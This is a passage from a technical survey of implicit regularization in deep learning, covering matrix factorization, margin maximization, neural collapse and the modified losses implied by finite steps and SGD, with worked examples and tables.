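The exponent is easy to derive when every factor is a single number $w$, so that $\sigma = w^N$. Each factor grows at a rate of $g$ times the product of the other $N - 1$ factors, or $w^{N-1}g$. The product of all $N$ factors then grows at $N w^{N-1}$ times that rate, which is $N w^{2N-2}g = N\sigma^{2-2/N}g$.

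With $N = 1$, a component's size has no effect on its growth. With $N = 2$, growth is proportional to size, as in the squared-weight model, and greater depth raises the exponent on size towards 2. Suppose two components both start at 0.001, and the pull $g$ on one is always half the pull on the other. Arora and colleagues showed that the pulls keep a fixed ratio like this when there is only one measurement and the singular vectors have stopped moving.

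| Depth $N$ | Growth rate | Size of the weaker component when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g$ | 0.50 |
| 2 | $2\sigma g$ | 0.032 |
| 3 | $3\sigma^{4/3} g$ | 0.0060 |
| 4 | $4\sigma^{3/2} g$ | 0.0038 |

At depth 3 or more, the weaker component levels off no matter how large the stronger one becomes. In this example, the weaker component's limit at depth 3 is 0.008. Training therefore tends towards matrices with a few large singular values and many tiny ones.

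Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When they revealed many entries, factorizations of every depth recovered the true matrix, which was also the minimum-nuclear-norm fit. When they revealed fewer, training ended at a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, and it reconstructed the missing entries better than the minimum-nuclear-norm fit. Effective rank is a smooth version of rank, computed by raising $e$ to the entropy of the singular values' shares of their total, so one dominant singular value gives about 1 and two equal ones give exactly 2. The effect was stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2, with no visible further increase at depth 4. They suspected that no single norm would describe this behaviour at any depth.

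### A problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled that question with a 2×2 matrix. Three entries are known and one is missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product of the two singular values is 1 for every $x$, so a larger $x$ makes one of them larger and the other smaller.

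| Missing entry $x$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1, 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Setting $x = 0$ minimizes the nuclear norm and several other standard norms. Minimizing any norm keeps $x$ bounded, whereas favoring low rank pushes $x$ towards infinity.

The outcome of training depends on the sign of this matrix's determinant, $W_{11}W_{22} - W_{12}W_{21}$. Razin and Cohen proved that this sign never changes under gradient flow from a balanced start. Every perfect fit has determinant $-1$, so if the determinant starts positive, training can approach a perfect fit but never reach one. As the loss goes to zero, $W_{12}W_{21}$ approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0. Since $W_{11}W_{22}$ has to stay above $W_{12}W_{21}$, the magnitude of $W_{11}$ grows without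 bound. When $W_{22}$ has fallen to 0.01, for instance, $W_{11}$ has to be about 100 or more. Every norm therefore goes to infinity, while the effective rank falls to 1.

With the usual random starts, the determinant is positive half the time, and making the start smaller does not change its sign. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss converges to zero covers only depth 2 and a start proportional to the identity matrix. In their experiments, the missing entry also grew at other depths, and more clearly at depth 3 than at depth 2. The example still works if the known zero is replaced by a small nonzero number $\epsilon$. The norms then stay finite, but they can be arbitrarily far above their minimum if $\epsilon$ is small enough.

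Strictly speaking, this left the 2017 conjecture standing, because the conjecture covers only runs that converge to a finite matrix.

### Learning one rank at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) gave the formal refutation in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They argued that training a two-factor model from very small initial weights amounts to a search they called greedy low-rank learning. The search starts at the zero matrix, adds a rank-1 piece in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent over rank-1 matrices until the loss stops falling. If the loss is still above its minimum, the search adds another piece and continues with rank 2, and so on.

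Gradient flow behaves like this search because the loss is nearly linear close to zero. The factor then follows $dU/dt = QU$, where $Q$ is minus the gradient of the loss at the zero matrix, and the part of $U$ along the top eigenvector of $Q$ grows exponentially faster than the rest. If the initialization is small enough, $UU^\top$ is almost exactly rank 1 by the time the linear approximation fails. When training then approaches a rank-1 matrix that does not minimize the loss, it slows down, and the next direction emerges in the same way, by growing exponentially faster than the rest. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow matches the search for the first piece. For later pieces, their proof relies on conditions that they expect to hold in general but did not prove. In experiments on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, the path of gradient descent approached that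 of the greedy search as the initialization shrank.

Because training searches greedily, it is easy to construct a problem where it doesn't find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The left matrix below has six known entries, and the other two matrices both match them.

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & 100 \\ ? & ? & 100 & ? \\ 1 & 100 & ? & ? \\ 100 & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 1 & 1 & 100 \\ 1 & 100 & 100 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 & 100 & 1 \\ 100 & 1 & 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100 & 1 & 100 \\ 100 & 10^4 & 100 & 10^4 \\ 1 & 100 & 1 & 100 \\ 100 & 10^4 & 100 & 10^4 \end{pmatrix}$$

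The middle matrix has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400, the smallest possible. The one on the right has rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to the right-hand matrix as the start shrinks to zero, provided the start has some component in the fastest-growing direction. This matrix has the smallest nuclear norm of any rank-1 fit, because every such fit has the form $vv^\top$ with $v = (a, 100a, 1/a, 100/a)$ for some number $a$, and its nuclear norm, $10{,}001\,(a^2 + 1/a^2)$, is smallest at $a = 1$. Once training can fit the data with a rank-1 matrix, it does not move on to a rank-2 matrix, however much smaller the norm would be.

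But a greedy search does not always find the lowest rank. Suppose only the diagonal of a 2×2 matrix is known, with entries 2 and 1. The greedy search fits the 2, then the 1, and ends at a diagonal matrix of rank 2. Gradient flow from a small multiple of the identity ends there too. Putting $\sqrt{2}$ in both missing entries gives a fit of rank 1 with the same nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues had used a problem of this kind to show that training does not minimize the standard penalties that approximate rank more closely than the nuclear norm does. So Razin and Cohen's suggestion that training minimizes rank is also only roughly right. The greedy account describes the path training takes, and where that path ends depends on which entries are known.

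How sharply the steps separate depends on the size of the start. If the learner knows the whole target matrix and starts at $\alpha$ times the identity, a component with target size $\mu$ follows

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{\alpha\mu}{\alpha + (\mu - \alpha)e^{-2\mu t}}.$$

It stays near zero until a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/2\mu$ and then rises quickly to $\mu$. If the target has components of size 4, 2 and 1 and training starts from $\alpha = 0.01$, the second component is already half learned when the first is 99% complete, so there is no real rank-1 stage. If training starts from $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the second component has reached only 0.02 when the first is 99% complete.

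This formula applies only when the initialization and the target share eigenvectors. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, gave an exact solution for any initialization and used it to determine how small the initialization must be, and when to stop, to get an approximation of a chosen rank. In the example above, their theorem for aligned initializations guarantees a clean separation, to within an error of 0.1, when $\alpha$ is below about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the matrix stays within 0.1 of the best rank-1 approximation from $t = 2.36$ to $t = 2.88$, and of the best rank-2 approximation from $t = 4.72$ to $t = 5.76$.

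Greater depth makes the separation less sensitive to the start, as it did for the L1 limit in the previous section. When a rank-1 matrix fits the data, Li and colleagues estimated that the leftover from other components is at least of order $\alpha^{1 - \mu_2/\mu_1}$ at depth 2, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two fastest growth rates near zero. For starts proportional to the identity, they proved that the leftover is only of order $\alpha$ at every depth from 3 on, so going beyond depth 3 helps little. If $\mu_2$ is half of $\mu_1$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the leftover is roughly one part in a thousand at depth 2 and one in a million at depth 3.

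Matrices of real data are rarely exactly low rank, because noise adds many small components. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied gradient descent with finite steps on a target with an added perturbation. They proved that a low-rank phase survives if the perturbation is small enough and the gaps between the target's eigenvalues are large enough. During this phase, the effective rank (the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value) stays close to that of the best low-rank approximation to the clean target. They also bounded how far the perturbation shifts the beginning and end of the phase. At depth 2, the number of steps before the phase ends is inversely proportional to the step size. Both this result and Min and Vidal's assume that the learner knows every entry, so they describe the order of learning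 but not how well training fills in missing entries.

### A single ReLU unit

Everything so far in this section concerns linear networks. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, asked whether any function of the weights, norm or not, could describe the bias of a nonlinear model. They chose the smallest one, a single ReLU unit trained by gradient flow from zero. Their data have three examples:

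| Input | Target output |
|---|---|
| $(3, -1, 0)$ | 16 |
| $(4, 2, 0)$ | 18 |
| $(0, \gamma, \gamma)$ | 0 |

For any $\gamma > 0$, the weights $(5, -1, s)$ fit perfectly whenever $s \le 1$, because the unit then outputs zero on the third input. The fit with the smallest L2 norm has $s = 0$, but training ends with a third weight near $-0.04$ for $\gamma = 1$, $-0.11$ for $\gamma = 2$ and $-0.21$ for $\gamma = 5$. At the start, the first two examples push the second weight up, so the unit is active on the third input, and the error there pushes the third weight below zero. Later the second weight turns negative and the unit switches off on the third input. The third weight then stops changing, because the third example contributes no gradient and the other two inputs have a zero in the third position.

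The value of $\gamma$ changes where training ends but not which weights fit the data perfectly. If training always minimized some function $R(w)$ among the perfect fits, $R$ would have the same minimum value at all three end points. Rotating and rescaling the data produces the same pattern everywhere in the space of weights, and Vardi and Shamir proved that $R$ must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero. A constant function cannot distinguish between perfect fits, so no function of the weights alone can describe the bias exactly.

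An approximate description is still possible. Vardi and Shamir proved that gradient flow on a ReLU unit never increases the distance from the weights to any perfect fit. The final weights are therefore at most as far from the smallest fit $w^*$ as zero is, so their norm is at most twice that of $w^*$. In the example with $\gamma = 5$, their norm exceeds that of $w^*$ by less than 0.1 per cent. When a unit with small weights fits the training data, a bound of this kind is enough for standard guarantees on new data.

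Adding a second layer gives the model $v \cdot \max(0, \langle w, x\rangle)$, for which gradient flow from very small initial weights keeps $|v|$ and the norm of $w$ nearly equal. Vardi and Shamir argued that this balance is the only bias a function of the weights could capture, though their argument relies on a convergence pattern that they saw in simulations but did not prove. They suggested looking for descriptions that are approximate or that depend on the training data. The greedy account of matrix factorization already depends on the data, since the loss on the known entries determines each new direction.

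## Classification past zero error: maximum margin and neural collapse

In one matrix problem of the last section, training could approach a perfect fit only by letting the weights grow without limit. This is the usual case in classification. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, a linear classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, and its exponential loss is $e^{-y\,w \cdot x}$. The more common logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$, is almost the same once $y\,w \cdot x$ is large, and cross-entropy extends it to several classes. If some $w$ classifies every example correctly, the data are linearly separable. Doubling that $w$ lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it, and gradient descent makes them grow forever. Only the direction of $w$ affects the predictions, so the implicit bias here is a preference for some directions over others.

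### Two examples and a slow turn

Take the examples $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, both labelled $+1$, and a boundary that has to pass through the origin. The exponential loss is $e^{-w_1} + e^{-2w_2}$, and under gradient flow each weight has its own equation:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = e^{-w_1}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 2e^{-2w_2}.$$

With $w = 0$ at $t = 0$, the solutions are $w_1 = \log(1 + t)$ and $w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 4t)$. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which here is $w_1$ divided by the L2 norm of $w$.

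| Time $t$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_1/w_2$ | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 3.00 | 1.54 | 0.012 | 0.839 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 5.30 | 1.74 | 0.00012 | 0.867 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 1.82 | 0.0000012 | 0.876 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 0 | 0.894 |

The weights first move in the direction $(1, 2)$, the sum of the two inputs, which leaves $(1, 0)$ only 0.447 from the boundary. But the output on $(0, 2)$ grows quickly, so that example's share of the gradient shrinks exponentially. Then $(1, 0)$ contributes more to the gradient, and the boundary turns away from it. In the limit both examples are equally far from the boundary, and no other boundary through the origin has a wider margin.

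If we add a third example at $(2, 2)$, its output in the limiting direction is three times that of each of the other two, so when their gradients have shrunk to about $1/t$, its gradient is about $1/t^3$. The sum of $1/t$ over time grows like $\log t$, but the sum of $1/t^3$ stays finite. The far example therefore moves the weights by only a bounded amount, which becomes negligible as the weights grow, and only the nearest examples determine the final direction.

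Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for every linearly separable dataset. With a small enough step size, the weights follow

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the vector with the smallest L2 norm for which $y\,w \cdot x \ge 1$ on every example. This vector points in the widest-margin direction. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. In the example, $\hat{w} = (1, \tfrac{1}{2})$ and $\rho$ approaches $(0, \log 2)$.

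The starting weights and the step size affect only $\rho$, so they don't change the limit. With the squared loss, by contrast, the scale of the starting weights could change the solution completely. The direction converges slowly, with an error that shrinks only like $1/\log t$ while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. The ratio in the table would reach 1.9 at a time of about $3 \times 10^{11}$ and 1.99 at about $10^{120}$. Real training therefore moves toward the limit but stops well short of it.

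The result also depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss instead fell like a power of the output, the gradient from $(2, 2)$ would remain a fixed fraction of the gradient from the nearest examples and would keep influencing the direction. Soudry and colleagues report a follow-up proof that losses with such tails do not lead to the maximum margin. When the boundary need not pass through the origin, the model is usually given an extra weight $b$ by appending a constant 1 to every input. Gradient descent then keeps $b$ small along with the other weights, so the limit is not quite the boundary with the widest margin in the original space.

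### Why test loss can rise while accuracy improves

The slow growth of the weights explains a pattern that can look like overfitting. If the limiting boundary misclassifies a held-out example, the model's confidence in the wrong label keeps increasing, and the loss on that example grows like $\log t$. The number of such mistakes can still fall as the margin widens. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization and recorded the following results.

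| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have left a network with an error above 10%. Soudry and colleagues recommend monitoring the error instead. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply to this network, because it covers a deep network only when a single layer is trained and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off.

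### Adam and other measures of margin

The direction also depends on the optimizer. Suppose the only example is $(1, 2)$, labelled $+1$. Gradient descent from zero moves along $(1, 2)$. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, always the one with the steepest gradient, so it changes only the second weight. Adam, the standard optimizer in deep learning, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. This cancels the factor of two between the gradients, so both weights move equally, apart from a tiny difference caused by the constant that prevents division by zero.

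| Optimizer | Final direction on $(1, 2)$ | Norm that defines the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(1, 2)$ | L2 |
| Coordinate descent | $(0, 1)$ | L1 |
| Adam on the full batch | $(1, 1)$ | L∞, the largest absolute weight |

In each row, the optimizer finds the direction that maximizes the smallest output divided by the stated norm. Earlier work on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, had established the L1 result for coordinate descent with small steps. Soudry and colleagues compared Adam with gradient descent on a small dataset after multiplying the second coordinate of every input by 20. After two million epochs, Adam had separated the classes but had not found the L2 maximum margin, while gradient descent was approaching it with or without momentum.

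Proofs of Adam's L∞ bias assume that every step uses all the training data. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam converges to the L2 maximum margin instead when each step uses one example. This can happen, for example, when all the coordinates of each input have the same absolute value. The squared gradient from any one example is then the same for every weight, and so are Adam's running averages of the squared gradients. Dividing by them scales every coordinate of the update equally, so the update is still a combination of the inputs, as in gradient descent. On the full batch, the gradients of different examples add up before Adam squares them, and the totals usually differ between weights.

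For general datasets, Baek and colleagues analyze the bias using a simplified algorithm that approximates Adam when its running averages decay very slowly. This algorithm maximizes a margin measured in a norm that depends on the data. The full-batch theorem is therefore an unreliable guide to Adam as engineers actually use it, with small batches, even on linear problems. Signum, a simpler optimizer that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, keeps the same bias with full or small batches. A later section discusses whether an optimizer's bias also changes which features a network learns.

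### Deep networks: a stationary point, which may not have the widest margin

Scaling the weights also scales the outputs of many deep networks. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no additive constants (biases), multiplying every weight by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Such a network is homogeneous of order $L$. Its normalized margin is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n \, y_n f(\theta; x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

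which does not change when the weights grow without changing direction.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied training after the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. They replaced the minimum in the normalized margin with a smooth approximation, $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the summed exponential loss. Under gradient flow, this smoothed margin never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. It approaches the true normalized margin as the loss falls. The theorem for gradient descent with finite steps requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU.

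Where the direction ends up is a more delicate matter. Maximizing the normalized margin is the same problem as finding the smallest weights with $y_n f(\theta; x_n) \ge 1$ for every example. Lyu and Li proved that any limiting direction, suitably rescaled, satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. These are the counterpart, for a problem with constraints, of the condition that the gradient is zero. In this case they require

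$$\theta = \sum_n \lambda_n \, y_n \nabla f(\theta; x_n), \qquad \lambda_n \ge 0,$$

with $\lambda_n = 0$ for every example whose $y_n f(\theta; x_n)$ exceeds 1. For a linear model, only the maximum-margin solution meets them. A deep network can have several solutions that meet them, with different margins.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this. Both examples have the label $+1$, their inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.28, 0.96)$, each of length 1, and the output is $a_1\max(0, u_1 \cdot x) + a_2\max(0, u_2 \cdot x)$. One unit pointing along $(0.6, 0.8)$, halfway between the inputs, can classify both examples correctly. With the other unit at zero, this solution can reach a normalized margin of 0.3, the largest possible. Suppose instead that the output weights start positive and each unit starts active on only one example, a different one for each unit. Each unit then receives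 gradients only from its own example and turns towards it. Because the inputs form an obtuse angle, this turn makes $u \cdot x$ more negative on the other example, so the unit stays inactive there. Training ends with one unit per example and a normalized margin of 0.25. That solution also satisfies the KKT conditions, and nearby starting weights lead to it as well.

Lyu and Li acknowledge this for the general case and leave stronger guarantees to future work. Some stronger guarantees exist for infinitely wide networks, which a later section discusses. Lyu and Li also tested how long training takes to widen the margin. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with a constant learning rate had a normalized margin of only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$. Longer training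 also made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the images, including test images.

Lyu and Li's theorem describes only limit points, so it left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they gave a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks made from standard homogeneous layers. They proved that under gradient flow the direction traces a path of finite length, so both the direction and the predictions converge. Their proof did not cover biases or skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, but in their experiment on CIFAR, the margins of a DenseNet, which has both, still converged.

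*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to nearly homogeneous networks. The simplest case is a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. In $f = wx + awx$, doubling both weights doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so the second dominates once the weights are large. Cai and colleagues call the dominant part the homogenization of the network. If the loss falls below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from homogeneous, the normalized margin increases almost steadily, and the direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the KKT conditions for the homogenization. These results hold for gradient descent with any step size, provided the loss is already small enough for that step size.

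The conditions still exclude many common architectures. The KKT result requires continuous gradients, which ordinary ReLU units lack. Residual image networks qualify as nearly homogeneous only without batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the batch. Softmax attention, used in most language models, also falls outside the theory because its attention weights stay between 0 and 1 however large the trained parameters become.

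### Neural collapse

Maximum margin describes the boundary. Researchers have also found a regular pattern in the features that a deep classifier computes just before its final linear layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these features during what they call the terminal phase, which begins when training error first reaches zero. They reported four tendencies and named them collectively neural collapse:

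1. The features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
2. Measured from the average of all the class means, the means become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, as wide as possible.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The classifier's decision becomes a choice of the class with the nearest mean.

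If $C$ vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)c = 0$, so $c = -1/(C-1)$. The means of three classes are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and those of four classes are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes, the cosine is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it is about $-0.001$, so the means are almost perpendicular.

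The evidence for neural collapse in image classifiers is broad. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models, using three families of convolutional network on seven datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, with 10 to 25 learning rates for each combination. They then kept the learning rate with the lowest final test error for each combination. In these networks, differences between features of the same class kept shrinking well after training error reached zero, and the angles between class means moved towards the predicted value. All of this training used weight decay, so the experiments do not isolate implicit regularization in the strict sense.

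Soudry and colleagues had proved that, for fixed features, training the final layer with cross-entropy leads to the multiclass maximum-margin classifier. Papyan and colleagues then proved that if the features have already collapsed to equally spaced points, this classifier must have the other two properties of neural collapse. These results don't explain why the features collapse or why they become evenly spaced.

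### Explaining collapse with free features

Most explanations of neural collapse replace the deep network with a much simpler model. They assume that the layers below the last one can produce any features, and treat each training example's feature vector $h$ as a variable to optimize. Mixon and colleagues proposed such an "unconstrained features" model in 2020, and Fang and colleagues proposed a related "layer-peeled" model in 2021.

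Collapse within classes then follows almost immediately if the objective includes a penalty on the squared size of the features. With the final layer fixed, each example's loss is a convex function of its own $h$, and adding the penalty makes it strictly convex, so exactly one $h$ is optimal. The loss depends on the example only through its label, so all examples of the same class have the same optimal $h$. The even spacing is harder to prove, but the idea is that moving one class mean away from a second can bring it nearer to a third, and when all classes have equally many examples, the best arrangement spaces every pair equally.

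These models account for the geometry but do not include the inputs. They predict the same collapse for random labels as for true ones, as long as the network can fit both, so they cannot explain why a network that fits true labels does well on new images.

### Does collapse explain generalization?

Papyan and colleagues believed that neural collapse improves generalization, and compared test accuracy when training error first reached zero with test accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, by a median of 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions were a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and both a ResNet and a DenseNet on ImageNet, with the ImageNet DenseNet losing 2.7 points. The comparison is also biased toward showing late improvement, because they chose the learning rates by test error at the last epoch.

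Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, questioned the connection between neural collapse and generalization. They noted that most experiments and theorems concern collapse only on training data, and defined two versions for test data. In the strong version, every new example lands on the point of its correct class, or of the most probable class if the label is uncertain. This cannot hold in general, because a network trained on ten images would then contain a perfect classifier. The weak version requires only that every new example land on one of the class points, even if it is the wrong one. This is possible in principle, but they did not find it in practice. For instance, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training images but not on the test images.

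With more training images, test features clustered more tightly while training features clustered less tightly. Hui and colleagues concluded that neural collapse is mainly an optimization phenomenon and that its connection to generalization is unclear. Even training features did not always collapse, since VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 kept a noticeable spread within classes.

They also found cases where more collapse made the features less useful for a different task. A fully collapsed feature records only an image's class, so a network trained to separate dogs from cats would have no information left to tell one breed from another. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), which distinguishes neural collapse from the degradation of generative models trained on their own output, still describes neural collapse as a structure that can improve generalization.

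Language models fit the original account poorly. Hui and colleagues note that models trained on huge internet text collections often see each passage less than once, so they never enter the terminal phase. Earlier experiments on image classifiers had nevertheless found that such training can match the test performance of networks that fit their training data. The geometry is also a problem if each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is treated as a class, because equal spacing of $C$ classes needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens but only 768 feature dimensions, so its class means cannot form the pattern that Papyan and colleagues found in image classifiers. The same context can also precede different tokens, so no training could make every prediction correct.

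## Large steps, noise and dropout: training as if on a different loss

Most of the theorems so far describe gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps on random batches, and engineers often add randomness of their own. Any of these can make training behave as if its loss contained an extra penalty. A model with two weights and one training example is enough to show how. Its output is $ab$, the target is 1, and the loss is

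$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2.$$

The perfect fits form the curve $ab = 1$, which passes through $(4, 0.25)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$. Any preference among these points comes from the training procedure. With error $r = ab - 1$, the gradient is $(rb, ra)$, so gradient flow never changes $a^2 - b^2$. The starting point therefore determines where on the curve training ends.

### The loss that finite steps follow

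As in the squared-weight model, finite steps shrink a quantity that gradient flow leaves unchanged. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by exactly $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, so moderate steps bring the two weights closer in size. From a start at $(3, 1)$, the end points are:

| Step size $\eta$ | End point | $a^2 - b^2$ | $a^2 + b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.850, 0.351) | 8.00 | 8.25 |
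| 0.1 | (2.794, 0.358) | 7.68 | 7.93 |
| 0.2 | (2.489, 0.402) | 6.03 | 6.35 |
| 0.3 | (1.281, 0.781) | 1.03 | 2.25 |

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a general version of this effect. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 H \nabla L$, plus smaller terms, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A step of gradient descent has only the first term. Now add a correction $\eta f$ to the flow, so that it becomes $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L + \eta f$. Over the same time this flow moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L + \eta^2(f + \tfrac{1}{2}H\nabla L)$, which agrees with the step if $f = -\tfrac{1}{2}H\nabla L$. That correction equals $-\tfrac{1}{4}\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, so gradient descent approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

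$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

The error per step is of order $\eta^3$, compared with $\eta^2$ for gradient flow on $L$ itself.

In the two-weight model, $\|\nabla L\|^2 = r^2(a^2 + b^2)$, so the penalty is larger where the weights are larger. Gradient flow on $\tilde L$ shrinks $a^2 - b^2$ at a rate of $\eta r^2$, which matches the exact factor for small steps, but the match worsens quickly as $\eta$ grows. Starting from $(3, 1)$ with $\eta = 0.02$, training lowers $a^2 - b^2$ by 0.038, while gradient flow on $\tilde L$ predicts 0.031. With $\eta = 0.1$, the actual decrease is 0.32 and the predicted one is 0.12.

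The penalty is zero at every perfect fit, because the gradient is zero there. It can change the path training takes to the curve but cannot move weights already on it. Barrett and Dherin also point out that the penalty does not help training escape a local minimum.

In fully connected networks of six widths, trained on MNIST with seven step sizes, larger steps were correlated with smaller gradients, higher test accuracy and less sensitivity to random changes in the weights. Step size affects other things too, so the penalty was also added to the loss explicitly. On CIFAR-10 this raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than 12%.

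### Where large steps cannot settle

The modified loss does not capture another effect of large steps. At a perfect fit, the loss has curvature (second derivative) $a^2 + b^2$ in the direction across the curve. Each step multiplies a small error by about $1 - \eta(a^2 + b^2)$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $2/(a^2 + b^2)$. At $(4, 0.25)$ the curvature is 16.06, so the limit on $\eta$ is about 0.125. The limit is 0.47 at $(2, 0.5)$ and 1 at $(1, 1)$.

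Suppose training starts at $(4, 0.26)$, just off the curve. With $\eta = 0.1$ it settles almost exactly at $(4, 0.25)$. With $\eta = 0.15$ the error changes sign at every step and grows for 13 steps, raising the loss from 0.0008 to about 2.5. These swings also shrink $a^2 - b^2$, which lowers the curvature until the error starts to fall. Training ends near $(3.10, 0.32)$, where the curvature is 9.7, well under the limit of 13.3 for this step size.

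Something similar happens in deep networks. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier findings that full-batch gradient descent increases the curvature until training becomes unstable. The loss then spikes without diverging and keeps falling unevenly, while the curvature stays close to the stability limit. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Min and colleagues report that recent theory explains it by a self-stabilization mechanism and a bias towards flat (low-curvature) minima.

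### Random batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the modified loss to small batches. They assumed that each epoch, or pass through the data, uses every example once. Let $m$ be the number of batches and $L_k$ the loss on batch $k$. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the weights after one epoch lie close to the path of gradient flow on

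$$\tilde L_{\text{SGD}} = L + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k\|^2.$$

The proof compares an epoch of SGD with gradient flow on $L$ over the same time. In an epoch, each batch's step changes the gradients of later batches. Every order of the batches has a reverse, so on average each pair of different batches contributes half of its interaction in each direction. Gradient flow also includes the interaction of each batch with itself. SGD lacks these terms, and the penalty accounts for the difference.

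This penalty can be positive where the full gradient is zero. For example, if the two-weight model is trained on two examples with the same input and the labels 0.5 and 1.5, one at a time, the average loss still has its minimum on the curve $ab = 1$. On that curve the two batches have errors of 0.5 and −0.5, so the penalty equals $\eta(a^2 + b^2)/16$, which is smallest where $a = b$. If the model can fit every example, the batch gradients and the penalty are all zero at a perfect fit.

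When gradients differ a lot between examples, the penalty is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, training with different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when this ratio was the same, as long as the batches were not too large.

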